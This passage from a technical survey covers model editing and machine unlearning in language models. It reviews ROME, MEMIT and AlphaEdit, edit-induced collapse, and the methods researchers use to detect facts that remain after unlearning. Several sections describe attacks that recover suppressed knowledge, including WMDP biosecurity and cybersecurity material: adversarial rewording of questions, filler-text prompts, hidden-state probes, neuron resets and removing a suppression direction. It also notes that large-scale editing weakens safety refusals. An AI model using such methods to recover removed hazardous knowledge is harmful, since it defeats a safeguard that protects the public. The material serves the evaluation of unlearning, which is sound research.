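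"Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT" tests its edits on CounterFact, a new set of 21,919 false statements to write into a model, such as that the physicist Pierre Curie worked in medicine. After a ROME edit, GPT-2 XL gave the new answer a higher probability than the old one in practically every case, and in 96% of paraphrases. For neighbours, meaning similar subjects for which the old answer should still hold, it gave the right answer the higher probability 75% of the time, compared with 78% before the edit. The edit also carried over to free text, in which the model wrote that Curie was known for inventing the first vaccine. Fifteen volunteers found the edited model's text somewhat less fluent than that of a model edited by restricted fine-tuning, a difference that did not show up in the automatic fluency score.

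### Many facts at once: MEMIT and AlphaEdit

ROME requires the new pair to fit exactly. *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) shows that its successor, MEMIT, pursues a relaxed version of the same objective, in which the new pairs need only fit as closely as possible in the least-squares sense. Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, stack the new keys into a matrix $K_1$ and the gaps into a matrix $R$, and solve for all the facts together:

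$$\Delta = R K_1^\top\,(C_0 + K_1K_1^\top)^{-1}$$

The matrix $C_0$, which represents the old memories, is the average of $kk^\top$ over ordinary text, multiplied by a constant, typically 15,000. A larger constant preserves old facts better but fits new ones less closely. MEMIT also spreads the edit over several layers, such as layers 3 to 8 in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights. It changes the lowest of these layers first to close part of the gap, then measures what remains and moves up to the next layer.

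With 10,000 CounterFact edits in one batch, MEMIT made GPT-J prefer the new answer for 99% of the original prompts and 89% of paraphrases. The score on neighbours, which are related subjects whose facts should not change, fell from 84% to 74%. When ROME was applied repeatedly, its scores had begun to fall after 32 edits, and after 10,000 they were 50% on all three measures. Each measure tests which of two answers is more probable, so 50% is chance level.

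MEMIT still trades old facts against new ones. Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, try to avoid the trade by confining the change to directions that the protected keys don't use. They collect the keys of 100,000 facts from Wikipedia in a matrix $K_0$ and construct a projection $P$ with $PK_0 = 0$. Any change of the form $\Delta P$ then leaves the protected facts alone:

$$(W + \Delta P)K_0 = WK_0$$

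For example, if every protected key had a zero in its third position, $P$ could keep the third number of a key and erase the rest. A new key of $(1, 2, 0.5)$ would then trigger the change through the 0.5, while the protected keys would not trigger it at all. With $K_p$ for the keys of earlier edits, which also need protection, the full update is

$$\Delta_{\mathrm{AlphaEdit}} = RK_1^\top P\,(K_pK_p^\top P + K_1K_1^\top P + I)^{-1}$$

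The guarantee is only approximate, because real keys use every direction at least a little and AlphaEdit treats a direction as free when its measured use (an eigenvalue of $K_0K_0^\top$) is below 0.01. It also protects only facts whose keys resemble those in the sample. After 2,000 edits to Llama-3-8B, the score on neighbouring facts had fallen from 89% to 68%, so many closely related facts were evidently not protected.

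### Collapse from a single edit

In *The Butterfly Effect of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2024) used ROME to teach GPT-J that Elon Musk had acquired Twitter. The model then wrote meaningless text and did little better than guessing on standard tests.

To measure how often a single edit causes collapse, the researchers applied each CounterFact edit to a fresh copy of the model and measured its perplexity on 50 ordinary sentences. Unedited models scored between 37 and 68, and anything above 1,000 counted as collapse. Single ROME edits caused 77 collapses in GPT-2 XL, 85 in GPT-J and 21 in Llama-2-7B. These were less than 0.4% of the edits, which explains why the collapses went unnoticed in earlier studies that reported averages. The worst edit raised GPT-J's perplexity from 50 to 184,391 and cut its accuracy at predicting the last word of a passage from 61% to zero.

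In the two GPT models, the subjects that triggered collapse were mostly single, common words at the start of the prompt, such as "Canada", "Flickr" and "Minecraft". In Llama-2-7B, they were usually names ending in a full stop, such as "Clint Murchison, Jr."

Two groups then independently found a fault in ROME's official code. As Gupta, Baskaran and Anumanchipalli (2024) report in *Rebuilding ROME*, the code doesn't compute the published formula. It uses two different keys, the averaged key $\bar k$ and the key $k_u$ from the bare prompt with no random text in front:

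$$\Delta_{\mathrm{code}} = \frac{(v_* - Wk_u)\,(C^{-1}\bar k)^\top}{(C^{-1}\bar k)^\top k_u}$$

The denominator is a kind of squared length when both keys are the same, so it can be tiny only if the key is tiny. Two different keys can bring it close to zero whenever they point in unrelated directions.

For example, suppose each key has two numbers, $C$ is the identity matrix (so it drops out), and the layer returns a single number that the edit must raise by 2. The averaged key is $(3, 1)$.

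| | Ordinary subject | Troublesome subject |
|---|---|---|
| Bare key | $(3, 1)$ | $(-1, 3.04)$ |
| Denominator | $9 + 1 = 10$ | $-3 + 3.04 = 0.04$ |
| Change to the weights | $2 \times (3,1)/10 = (0.6, 0.2)$ | $2 \times (3,1)/0.04 = (150, 50)$ |
| Output change for the bare key | 2 | 2 |
| Output change for an unrelated key, $(1,-2)$ | 0.2 | 50 |
| Output change for the subject after other words | 2 | 500 |

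The two bare keys are about equally long, and both edits produce exactly the output the formula specifies for the bare prompt. But the second edit also moves an unrelated word's output by 50. This disrupts the later layers much as RMU does, but on every subject, so the model collapses generally. Gupta and colleagues show a typical case in which the model repeats one word endlessly.

The measured denominators are close to those in the example. Yang, Sun and colleagues (2024) found in *Understanding the Collapse of LLMs in Model Editing* that the denominator averaged 0.04 in collapse cases and 9.60 in ordinary ones for GPT-2 XL, and 0.04 and 12.78 for GPT-J. The numerators differed between collapse and ordinary cases only by a factor of about two.

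Yang and colleagues traced the large difference between the two keys for "Canada", which most subjects don't show, to its position as the first token of the text. The first token has no earlier tokens to draw information from, and its key in the middle layers looks quite different from the key of the same word later in a sentence. If the subject is the first token, $k_u$ has this unusual form, but $\bar k$ does not, because it comes from texts with other words in front. Llama and Mistral models avoid the problem because their software inserts a special marker before every text. When the researchers removed the marker, these models collapsed too. The cause of Llama-2's trouble with full stops is still unknown.

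Using $\bar k$ throughout prevents the collapse. On GPT-2 XL's collapse cases, the highest perplexity after an edit fell from 26,085 to 71, but only 5% of those edits took effect. The new answer was stored under the averaged key, while the plain question still produced the first-token key and so retrieved the old value. For unlearning, this means the model still works but usually retains the fact it was supposed to lose. Yang and colleagues raised the success rate to 100% by putting random words in front of the test question, though it reached only 17% on paraphrases, and a developer can't expect users to begin their questions with random words.

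### Damage that builds up over many edits

Even with the denominator corrected, edits still cause a slower kind of damage. Each edit slightly disturbs the facts whose keys overlap with its own, and these disturbances accumulate even if each edit is harmless by itself. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) found that MEMIT has a much longer phase of gradual forgetting than ROME and is less vulnerable to any single edit, though its edits don't always succeed.

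The *Butterfly Effect* experiments also show the difference between sudden and gradual damage. Yang and colleagues made 107 ordinary edits in a row to Llama-2-7B, which left its perplexity at about 37 with ROME and raised it to 100 with MEMIT. When they instead used the 107 edits that had each collapsed at least one model on its own, perplexity rose to about $10^{11}$ with ROME and 68,500 with MEMIT. In nearly every combination of editor and model, the model collapsed within 60 of these edits.

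With the corrected formula, ROME can make many more edits before the model fails. Gupta and colleagues made 5,000 consecutive edits to GPT-J without a sudden collapse. The weight changes still grew steadily, and the researchers expect performance to decline eventually.

In the most thorough recent test of AlphaEdit, *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"* (Suresh and Hariharan, 2026) reproduced the method's main results at 2,000 edits and then continued to 10,000, measuring after every thousand. Performance was stable up to 3,000 edits and deteriorated after about 5,000. Editing on this scale also lowered scores on reading comprehension and common-sense tests, and weakened the models' refusals on a safety benchmark. Weaker refusals are a problem when editing is used to remove hazardous knowledge, because refusals are often the other safeguard.

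| Editor and model | Edits in sequence | Prefers the new answer | After paraphrasing | Neighbours right: before → after | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME, official code, GPT-J | 5,000 | 62% | 59% | 83% → 52% | Gupta and colleagues |
| ROME, corrected, GPT-J | 5,000 | 98% | 96% | 83% → 60% | Gupta and colleagues |
| MEMIT, Llama-3-8B | 2,000 | 66% | 65% | 89% → 52% | Fang and colleagues |
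| AlphaEdit, Llama-3-8B | 2,000 | 99% | 94% | 89% → 68% | Fang and colleagues |
| AlphaEdit, Llama-3.2-1B | 2,000 | 92% | 87% | 85% → 60% | Suresh and Hariharan |

Scores in the neighbour column drop sharply even for the best editing methods. An unlearning method with the same drop would lose a lot of adjacent knowledge long before its output became incoherent.

Suresh and Hariharan point out that AlphaEdit has a limited number of free directions, which it computes once from a fixed sample. A steady stream of deletion requests would eventually use them up.

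The evidence on coherence is less clear. Fang and colleagues report that Llama-3-8B's fluency score fell slightly, from 635 to 622. In the reproduction it was about 569 both before and after editing, and Suresh and Hariharan could not fully explain why some of their text-quality scores differed from the published ones. The fluency score measures how varied the word sequences are, so these results suggest that 2,000 edits didn't make the model repetitive, but they don't rule out other damage. In one *Butterfly Effect* case, a model had a good fluency score of 612 but a perplexity of 6,275.

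### What an edit leaves behind

Even an edit that works perfectly can leave the fact recoverable, because editors change an association in only one direction. Meng and colleagues note that "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" and "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle" need separate edits. Overwriting Vik's birthplace therefore does not address questions that ask for novelists born in Bergen. A question that describes Vik through her books, without naming her, may not produce the edited key either.

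CounterFact's success score doesn't test for any of this. A model that ranks Bergen a close second to Aarhus counts as a success, although sampling a few replies would reveal that Bergen is still a likely answer.

In *ZeroUnlearn*, Lin, Yang and colleagues (2026) measured the probability of the old answer directly. They tried to make Llama-3.2-3B forget 1,000 CounterFact facts, using an end-of-text marker instead of a false fact as the new answer.

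| Method | Old answer, original question | Old answer, rephrased question | Perplexity on ordinary text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 22.1% | 19.6% | 12.9 |
| Gradient ascent | 0% | 0% | over 1,000 |
| ROME | 21.9% | 19.6% | 12.9 |
| MEMIT | 13.8% | 14.5% | 12.8 |
| AlphaEdit | 1.4% | 10.2% | 12.8 |
| ZeroUnlearn-GD | 0% | 5.1% | 13.1 |

AlphaEdit nearly eliminated the old answer when the question kept its original wording, but the answer retained half of its probability when the question was reworded. All the editors did worse on a second set of 1,000 questions, where AlphaEdit lowered the old answer's probability only from 34% to 28%. Gradient ascent removed the answers in both tests, but it also removed the model's ability to write.

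ROME's row is weaker evidence than the other rows. The edited model behaved almost the same as the unedited one, which is so different from ROME's results elsewhere that the edits may not have taken effect. There is also no model retrained without the facts to compare against, so we can't tell how much of the remaining probability is ordinary guessing.

ZeroUnlearn attacks the old value explicitly. If the columns of $M_f$ are the values that the layer used to return for the forget facts, with keys $K_f$, the method adds the penalty

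$$\lVert M_f^\top \hat W K_f\rVert^2$$

which is zero when the new outputs are perpendicular to all the old ones. Ordinary editors only move the output towards a new target, so a component of the old value can remain. The extra erasure had a price, since the model's score on neighbouring facts fell from 20.6 to 12.4, compared with 15.7 for AlphaEdit. And because the new answer is the end-of-text marker, a successful reply is an empty one, which makes this topic-limited degeneration by design.

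The old answer can also remain inside the model when it no longer appears in the output. Patil, Hase and Bansal (2023), in *Can Sensitive Information Be Deleted from LLMs?*, edited facts out of GPT-J with ROME and similar methods, then read the intermediate hidden states through the model's output matrix, as TULIP does. Deleted answers were often readable there. Reading the hidden states and rephrasing the questions together recovered supposedly deleted facts 38% of the time. An attack counted as successful if the answer appeared anywhere in a short list of candidates. An attacker would still have to pick it out, but a short list may be enough for a telephone number or a password. A plausible explanation is that editors alter only one or a few layers, so other layers can still contribute the old information, even if the edited value outweighs it by the end.

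An edited model may not even give the new answer. *The Mirage of Model Editing* (2025) found that success rates fell from about 96% in earlier reports to 38.5% under more realistic testing. Many earlier tests fed the model the correct beginning of the new answer while checking each next token, so one wrong word could not lead to another. When the model had to generate the whole answer itself, errors built up. A near-perfect editing score is therefore poor evidence that a user would see the new answer. The study didn't measure how often the old answer came back, so it doesn't give a rate of retained facts.

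Someone who has the weights can also find traces of an edit in them. According to *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025), the rank-one form of a ROME update can help identify which layer the developer changed, and the altered matrix can help identify what kind of fact the developer edited.

### Editors compared with unlearning methods

In *Editing as Unlearning*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared five editing methods with gradient ascent and three other unlearning methods. They used the editors to replace the original answer with a refusal, such as "I don't know". The editors were ROME, MEMIT, AlphaEdit, GRACE and WISE, the last two of which keep their edits in a separate memory.

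The researchers tested unlearning on 217 TOFU questions about real authors and world facts, which the models had learned in their original training. They also used PISTOL, a set of 400 questions about invented sales and employment contracts, which they taught the models shortly before unlearning. The table shows the word overlap between Llama-2-7B's answers and the correct ones after an attempt to remove 40 of the world facts or 20 of the contract questions. A good method has a low forget score and a high retain score.

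| Method | World facts: forget | World facts: retain | Contracts: forget | Contracts: retain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.16 | 0.69 |
| Gradient difference | 0.30 | 0.62 | 0.25 | 0.80 |
| DPO | 0.36 | 0.45 | 0.18 | 0.86 |
| ROME | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| MEMIT | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| GRACE | 0.65 | 0.82 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| WISE | 0.28 | 0.76 | 0.68 | 0.94 |
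| AlphaEdit | 0.08 | 0.69 | 0.05 | 0.25 |

On the world facts, AlphaEdit and WISE beat every unlearning method. Among the models that still worked, AlphaEdit was also the least affected by rephrased questions. Its forget score rose from 0.08 to 0.14, while gradient difference's rose from 0.30 to 0.42. The ranking reversed on the contracts, where WISE left most of the targeted answers in place and AlphaEdit lost three quarters of what it should have kept.

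Li and colleagues' own results don't support their conclusion that AlphaEdit and WISE perform well in all their settings. When AlphaEdit was used to make Llama-2-7B forget 40 contract questions, the retain score was 0.01. The score on world facts was still 0.73, so the damage was mostly confined to contracts. On Mistral-7B, another open model, both scores were 0.02, and the model was useless on everything they tested. The contracts share a format and vocabulary, so their keys probably overlap heavily, and AlphaEdit's sample of protected Wikipedia facts would not have covered them. The researchers also cut the sample size for MEMIT and AlphaEdit to 1,000 to save computing time, so both may do better with their usual settings.

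The wording of the refusal clearly affected the results. With randomly chosen "I don't know" sentences as targets, AlphaEdit sometimes made the model forget the fact but output stray words such as "times". Li and colleagues then had the model write its own refusal for each question before editing, naming the subject and saying it had no information about it. Twenty volunteers rated the resulting replies as more relevant to the question for both AlphaEdit and WISE. They also rated AlphaEdit's replies as more trustworthy, but WISE's as slightly less so. The tailored refusals also generalized better to rephrased questions, presumably because the model could learn to connect the question's subject with the refusal.

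Refusals also offer a way around the limit on the number of edits, because many questions can share one refusal, whereas ordinary edits each need their own new answer. Li and colleagues split a larger forget set of 80 questions into 16 groups of five and edited each group as a single question. They scored each method by adding the retain score to one minus the forget score, so a perfect method gets 2 and a useless model gets about 1. Grouping raised ROME from about 1.0 to 1.62 and MEMIT to 1.63, about level with AlphaEdit at 1.64 and slightly above gradient difference at 1.60.

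These scores all come from the models' replies. Li and colleagues didn't look for the old answers in intermediate layers or try to restore them by further training. Their results therefore show that some editing methods can suppress facts as well as unlearning methods do, but not whether any of them removes a fact.

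## Finding retained facts without changing the model

The simplest way to look for a retained fact is to ask for it in other words. If that fails, a researcher can compare the probabilities the model assigns to several possible answers, or examine its hidden states as it processes the question. These tests don't change the weights, and they often give different results for the same model.

### Changing the question

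In *Can LLMs Truly Forget?*, Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues (2026) at Microsoft and the University of Massachusetts Amherst tested how much information they could recover after unlearning by persistently rewording prompts. They trained Llama-3.2-3B on all of TOFU, then applied six unlearning methods to the model. Two of the methods only add something to the prompt and leave the weights unchanged. Their forget quality, where 1 is perfect, fell to nearly zero as the forget set grew, so the researchers continued with the other four: NPO, SimNPO, RMU and AltPO. AltPO penalizes the old answer and rewards plausible alternatives. Several of these four methods scored above 0.91 for forget quality.

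A second language model then rewrote the 40 questions about two forgotten authors in eight styles, including role play, multiple choice and sentence completion. If an attempt failed, it revised the question and tried again. A third model scored how much of the reference answer each reply revealed, and any score above 0.2 counted as a recovery. The attacks succeeded 72.8% to 84.3% of the time, depending on the unlearning method, compared with 87.5% for the model before unlearning.

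A success rate of about four fifths doesn't mean the models kept that share of the facts, because they could have guessed some of the answers. The judge's scores closely followed word overlap, with a correlation of 0.92 with ROUGE-L across 1,280 replies, and plausible guesses about TOFU authors share many words with the true answers. Some of the question styles may also help the model guess. A retrained reference would therefore also succeed some of the time under the same attacks. If it succeeded 70% of the time, the unlearned models would be close to that standard, but if it succeeded only 20% of the time, they would have kept most of what they were supposed to lose.

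The researchers checked ten replies by hand and agreed with the judge's verdict on only seven. All the attacks targeted one small model and two invented authors.

Questions in seven other languages produced only 2.95% leakage. This could mean that the forgetting carried over from English, but these questions weren't adversarially rewritten, and a judge trained on TOFU's English answers might miss some leaks in Hindi or Japanese. The study is good evidence that a high forget quality score doesn't predict how a model will respond to a determined questioner, but weaker evidence about how many facts remain.

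Sometimes changing the question format is enough to reveal a retained fact, without any attack. In *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?*, Paul, Patwardhan and Cohan (2026) collected 438 claims from 245 papers, drawn from computer science, medicine and a list of retractions. For each claim, they generated true-or-false, multiple-choice, fill-in-the-blank and assertion–reason questions, and split them by type into two sets. They trained the model to forget the answers in one set, then tested it on both. A model that had lost the claim would fail on both sets.

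The table shows the percentage of exactly correct answers in six of the runs, along with accuracy on MMLU, the general exam.

| Claims, model and method | Questions used for unlearning | Held-back questions | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer science, OLMo-3-7B, gradient difference | 94 → 58 | 89 → 88 | 58.8 → 56.4 |
| Medicine, OLMo-3-7B, gradient difference | 79 → 36 | 66 → 61 | 58.8 → 57.2 |
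| Computer science, Llama-3-8B, gradient difference | 78 → 38 | 94 → 89 | 64.7 → 60.9 |
| Computer science, OLMo-3-7B, gradient difference, sets swapped | 89 → 84 | 94 → 78 | 58.8 → 57.5 |
| Medicine, Llama-3-8B, NPO with a retain term | 72 → 27 | 56 → 15 | 64.8 → 47.3 |
| Retracted papers, Llama-3-8B, NPO with a retain term | 76 → 2 | 85 → 44 | 64.8 → 56.4 |

In the first three rows, which show the usual result, the model got many more of the training questions wrong but could still answer most of the held-back questions about the same claims. Its answer probabilities followed the same pattern. In six gradient-difference runs on OLMo, Paul and colleagues scored how far the model had drifted from a reference model. The scores were between 2.9 and 7.8 on the training questions and always below 1 on the held-back questions.

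In the fourth row, oddly, scores fell more on the held-back questions than on the ones used for unlearning. In the last two rows, the forgetting did carry over, but MMLU accuracy fell by 8 to 17 percentage points. A score of 2% is also suspicious, because guessing would score far higher on true-or-false or multiple-choice questions. Unless nearly all the questions in that set were fill-in questions, the model had probably stopped giving answers in the required form. Exact-match scoring can't distinguish that from forgetting the claims.

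### Ranking answers instead of reading the reply

Suppose a multiple-choice test asks where Jorunn Vik was born, with the options A) Oslo, B) Bergen, C) Aarhus and D) Trondheim. After unlearning, the model might give its next token these probabilities:

| Next token | "the" | line break | B | A | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.55 | 0.38 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

Greedy decoding produces "the", which isn't a valid answer. But B is clearly the most likely of the four letters, with 0.04 of their combined probability of 0.07. A score based on the output marks the model wrong, while one based on the ranking of the letters marks it right.

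*Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods* (Jang, Hossain and colleagues, 2025) compared the two scores on the WMDP biosecurity questions. The original Zephyr-7B answered 66.5% correctly. After RMU, which scrambles hidden states on the forget set's topic, the model gave a valid letter only 40% of the time, and about 40% of those letters were correct. The ELM model gave a valid letter for 90% of the questions but was right only about 30% of the time.

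The two models nevertheless had about the same overall accuracy, because the researchers counted every invalid reply as a random guess, worth 25%. Other rules would give quite different results, as a rough calculation from these figures shows:

| Treatment of invalid replies | RMU | ELM |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as wrong | 16% | 27% |
| Count them as random guesses | 31% | 30% |
| Leave them out | 40% | 30% |

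RMU looks like the more thorough method under the strictest rule but the less thorough one under the most lenient. The 40% is hard to interpret because the questions the model still answers with a valid letter may be the ones that unlearning affected least.

Ranking the letters by probability avoids this choice. Jang, Hossain and colleagues found that the letter ranking closely agreed with the output score across the methods. They concluded that wrongly formatted answers and refusals generally don't mask knowledge in unlearned models.

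That conclusion may be too strong, because the letter ranking tests more than one ability. The model must know that Vik came from Bergen and also connect Bergen with the letter B. If unlearning has disrupted that connection on the forget set's topic, all four letters may be about equally likely even though the model still prefers "Bergen" to "Oslo". A researcher can remove the letters and compare the answers themselves. For each candidate answer $y_k$ to question $x$, a common score is the average log-probability per token,

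$$s_k = \frac{1}{|y_k|}\log \pi_\theta(y_k \mid x)$$

and the model's choice is the answer with the highest score. Dividing by the length $|y_k|$ keeps long answers from losing simply because they contain more tokens.

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (November 2026), Shone and Dunlap, two researchers at Anthropic, tested public models that other groups had trained to forget the cybersecurity part of WMDP. Instead of having the models choose an answer letter, they compared the probabilities of the answer texts. They conclude that most of the unlearning methods they tested appear to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. According to the Chinese news site Ifeng (凤凰网, *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活*, 2026), some of the models scored close to 25% on the ordinary test, about the same as guessing, but 14 of the 23 models still ranked the correct answer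 text first on most of the questions they had been able to answer before unlearning.

The wording of the options can give away some answers, so a model without the knowledge might also score above 25%. We can't tell how far above without a retrained reference model. Still, the clues would have to be very strong for such a model to rank the right answer first on more than half the questions.

The two studies used different subjects and models, so their results don't directly contradict each other. But much of the difference in results probably comes from the answer letters, because ranking A, B, C and D can miss knowledge that ranking the answers themselves reveals.

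Changing the prompt can affect measured accuracy as much as changing the scoring method. Jang, Hossain and colleagues found that adding one kind of irrelevant filler text to the prompt raised the ELM model's accuracy to 57.3%, most of the way back to the original model's. None of the other seven unlearning methods showed a comparable recovery. But four of them, including gradient difference and TAR (which is designed to resist tampering), had lowered the models' scores on a short version of MMLU. Those models may have resisted the prompts partly because they had become less capable overall.

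### Common facts are harder to remove

How often a fact appeared in training affects both how well unlearning works and how much the choice of test matters. Krishnan, Reddy and Mosbach (2025), in *Not All Data Are Unlearned Equally*, showed this first with small models trained from scratch on 10,000 invented biographies. One group of people appeared ten times as often as the rest. They then used gradient ascent, SimNPO or training on "I don't know" to make the models forget certain details. They applied these methods only to questions and answers, but tested the models on both those questions and sentences from the biographies.

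A direct question about Vik would be "Where was Jorunn Vik born?", while a completion test would use a biography that breaks off after "Jorunn Vik was born in". When the smallest model was trained by gradient ascent to forget people's employers, its score on direct questions fell below 20% for both common and rare people. But its score for completing the biographies stayed about 20 percentage points higher for common people than for rare ones. After training on "I don't know", the model had learned a new reply to the question but could still complete a sentence with the fact, and its completion score never fell below 98% for either group.

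With gradient ascent, the problem worsened as models grew from 20 million to 210 million weights. The larger models were better at suppressing the answers to questions while still completing the biographies, so the gap between the two tasks widened.

The researchers drew a new sentence template for each copy of a biography, so the common biographies also appeared in more varied wording. The experiment therefore doesn't separate the effect of repetition from that of variety. The two usually go together in real training data, and variety could well matter more, since unlearning one wording has little effect on the others.

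Krishnan and colleagues repeated the test with real facts in OLMo-7B, whose training data is public. They counted how often the two parts of a fact, such as a country and its capital, appeared within 200 tokens of each other, and tried to remove either 100 common facts or 100 rare ones. The common facts had appeared at least 100 times as often as the rare ones. When tested with rephrased questions, the model had forgotten fewer of the common facts than the rare ones for a comparable loss of general ability.

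When the model no longer produced the answers to questions about common facts, a probability test still detected them. The test used a prompt that gave a question with its correct answer and asked whether the pair was true, then compared the probabilities the model assigned to "True" and "False". The scores for common facts stayed at 99% or above. A model that assigned "True" the higher probability for every pair could also score high, but this explanation is unlikely because the scores for rare facts fell. The model could apparently still recognize correct answers, which is easier than producing them.

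This is a reason to be cautious about TOFU. A model learns TOFU's invented authors from brief training on 20 questions each, so the facts about them probably resemble the rare ones in OLMo. A method that works on these facts may do much worse on facts about a politician's birthplace or a famous novel.

Probability tests can also miss damage. As unlearning progressed, OLMo got worse at answering ordinary questions, especially without worked examples in the prompt, but its scores on two short benchmarks based on answer probabilities didn't decline. The model still ranked the right answers highly but was less able to write them. A developer who uses only probability tests could find the retained facts but miss the decline in the model's written answers.

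### Why decoding a fact is not enough

Every method so far depends on what the model produces at its last layer. A probe looks earlier. The researcher records hidden states $h$ while the model reads many questions, then trains a classifier to predict the answers from them. A linear probe gives each possible answer $k$ the score

$$a_k \cdot h + b_k$$

and selects the highest. Training adjusts only the probe's own numbers, $a_k$ and $b_k$, and leaves the language model unchanged.

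A probe can find an answer that the model never uses. Suppose a hidden state contains two numbers, and the second is positive for writers from Bergen and negative for writers from Oslo. A probe can read the birthplace from that number perfectly. But if the later layers multiply it by zero, changing its sign has no effect on the reply. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) lists as one limitation of probes that they detect correlations rather than causes.

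The probe may also have learned the answer from its own training. A hidden state in Zephyr-7B has 4,096 numbers, which is enough for a linear probe to fit almost any labels, even random ones, on a few hundred questions. Researchers therefore have to test it on questions that weren't in its training data. Even then, the probe might score Bergen above Madrid because Vik's name is Norwegian. The same procedure would work on a model that had never been trained on text about Vik, so researchers should again compare the result with the retrained reference.

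To establish that the model uses the information, a researcher has to change the relevant part of the hidden state and see whether the answer changes. The model's behaviour can provide supporting evidence. For example, Eldan and Russinovich trained the "Who's Harry Potter?" model on generic substitutes for the novels. According to the abstract of a 2024 study listed by MATS, a research training programme, its internal representations contained about as much knowledge of the books as the original model's. It also answered questions about Harry Potter as well as the original did, so at least some of that knowledge was still usable.

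Failure to decode a fact doesn't prove that it is gone. Jang, Hossain and colleagues trained probes to predict the correct option on biosecurity questions and found nothing useful at any layer after RMU. After ELM, the probes also did poorly on the ordinary questions, but accuracy rose sharply when the researchers added filler text, even though the weights were the same. A probe reads only the hidden states that a particular prompt produces, and the ordinary questions didn't produce states from which the probe could read ELM's answer. RMU's result could have the same cause, and a different prompt might make the answers readable.

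### Undoing the suppression inside the model

Shone and Dunlap went further by changing the models' internal signals and observing which answers came back. They worked with individual neurons, the entries of the vector $k$ that a feed-forward layer multiplies by its second matrix $W$. If $w_i$ is column $i$ of that matrix, the layer's output is

$$Wk = \sum_i k_i w_i$$

so each neuron adds its own fixed vector $w_i$ to the hidden state, and its activation $k_i$ determines how much. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B responds both to questions about a password-cracking tool, John the Ripper, and to questions about the author of the fourth Gospel. That looks like an odd mixture until one examines its output, which in both cases makes the word "John" more likely.

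Shone and Dunlap's companion post, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (2026), investigates how models recall facts. Making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, most of which represent related concepts. Ifeng reports that it took between 44 and 273 neurons for 15 of 18 facts, in models with about 460,000 neurons. When the researchers interfered with the neurons behind the answer that Gabriel García Márquez wrote *One Hundred Years of Solitude*, the model named another Latin American writer, Jorge Luis Borges. A model that had successfully unlearned a single fact might behave roughly like this, making a fluent guess from the clues that remain.

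Most of the unlearned models behaved differently, and Shone and Dunlap found two main ways in which training had lowered their scores.

**Topic-triggered disruption.** Text about cybersecurity changes the hidden states in a way that disrupts later calculations. The researchers compare this to a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger. Text on other subjects doesn't contain the trigger, so the model works as before. The methods that did best on the ordinary multiple-choice test mostly worked this way, which makes sense because a disruption tied to a whole topic also affects questions the model didn't see during unlearning. The RMU model that produced gibberish whenever it saw the word "Challenger" is probably an extreme case with a very narrow trigger.

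In **late suppression**, the model computes the answer in its middle layers, and the last layers then suppress it. Ifeng lists gradient ascent, NPO, SimNPO and TAR as methods with this effect. These methods increased the activation of neurons that had been active on all kinds of text, by a factor of 3 to 50 in most cases and by several hundred with TAR.

Neurons that are active on everything can't be storing one particular fact, but amplifying them can still hide an answer, probably because language models rescale the hidden state to a standard length before turning it into logits. Suppose the part of the hidden state that favours "Bergen" has size 3, and a perpendicular part, which these neurons supply for every text, has size 4. The whole vector has length 5, so rescaling it to length 1 shrinks the "Bergen" part to 0.6. If the neurons become ten times as active, the perpendicular part grows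 to 40, and the "Bergen" part is only 0.07 after rescaling. The "Bergen" part still has size 3 before rescaling, but it now has little influence on the output.

This also supports Kim and colleagues' suspicion that training on an output loss may disrupt only the last stage. Shone and Dunlap's evidence is more direct because they examined models after unlearning.

The researchers also tried to reverse the suppression. In several models, resetting a few dozen neurons to their state before unlearning made some of the correct answers rank first again. This suggests that the models had retained those facts, but the reset may have restored part of them from the original model. Kim and colleagues showed that a transplanted hidden state can carry the answer, and a few dozen neurons could hold part of a fact.

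Another experiment avoids most of this problem. On cybersecurity questions, unlearning had shifted the models' hidden states in a common direction. If $d$ is a vector of length 1 in that direction, a researcher can remove the shift by calculating

$$h' = h - (h \cdot d)\,d$$

For example, if $d = (0, 0, 1)$ and unlearning has changed a hidden state from $(2, 1, 0)$ to $(2, 1, 10)$, the formula sets the third number back to zero and leaves the other two unchanged. In a real model, the later layers then receive a hidden state much closer to what they were trained to process.

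The researchers did this with K-FADE and another method, CUT. The models ranked the correct answer first on 32% to 47% of questions before the change and, Ifeng reports, on 72% to 84% afterwards. Using the same direction for every question can't supply the answers to hundreds of different questions, so most of that knowledge must still have been in the models.

The starting figures are all below half, so if they refer to the same questions as the earlier comparison, these models were among the nine that did not rank most of the known answers first. A developer who relied on answer probabilities might have concluded that the models had lost most of the knowledge. The right answer still didn't come first on 16% to 28% of questions. The models may really have lost those facts, or the unlearning may have disturbed those answers in more than one direction.

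## Finding retained facts by further training or rounding the weights

A model may retain a fact that no prompt or probe can reveal. To find such facts, researchers can use a relearning test, in which they briefly train the unlearned model and check whether forgotten facts return.

If the training data contains the forgotten answers, the model may simply relearn them, so the tester has to leave some out. Suppose a developer has tried to make a model forget the birthplaces of five novelists, including Jorunn Vik, who was born in Bergen. A tester trains the model on the other four birthplaces, which give no clue to Vik's, and then asks where she was born. If the model now answers Bergen much more often than guessing would explain, the fact must have been in the weights. The test works only if unlearning hid all five facts in much the same way, so that reversing it for four also reverses it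 for the fifth.

### Testing on independent facts

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, built a careful version of this test. They start from a strict definition of removal. Let $Y$ be the answer to a question, $\theta$ the weights after ordinary training and $U(\theta)$ the weights after unlearning. The model has lost the answer only if

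$$I(U(\theta), Y) = 0$$

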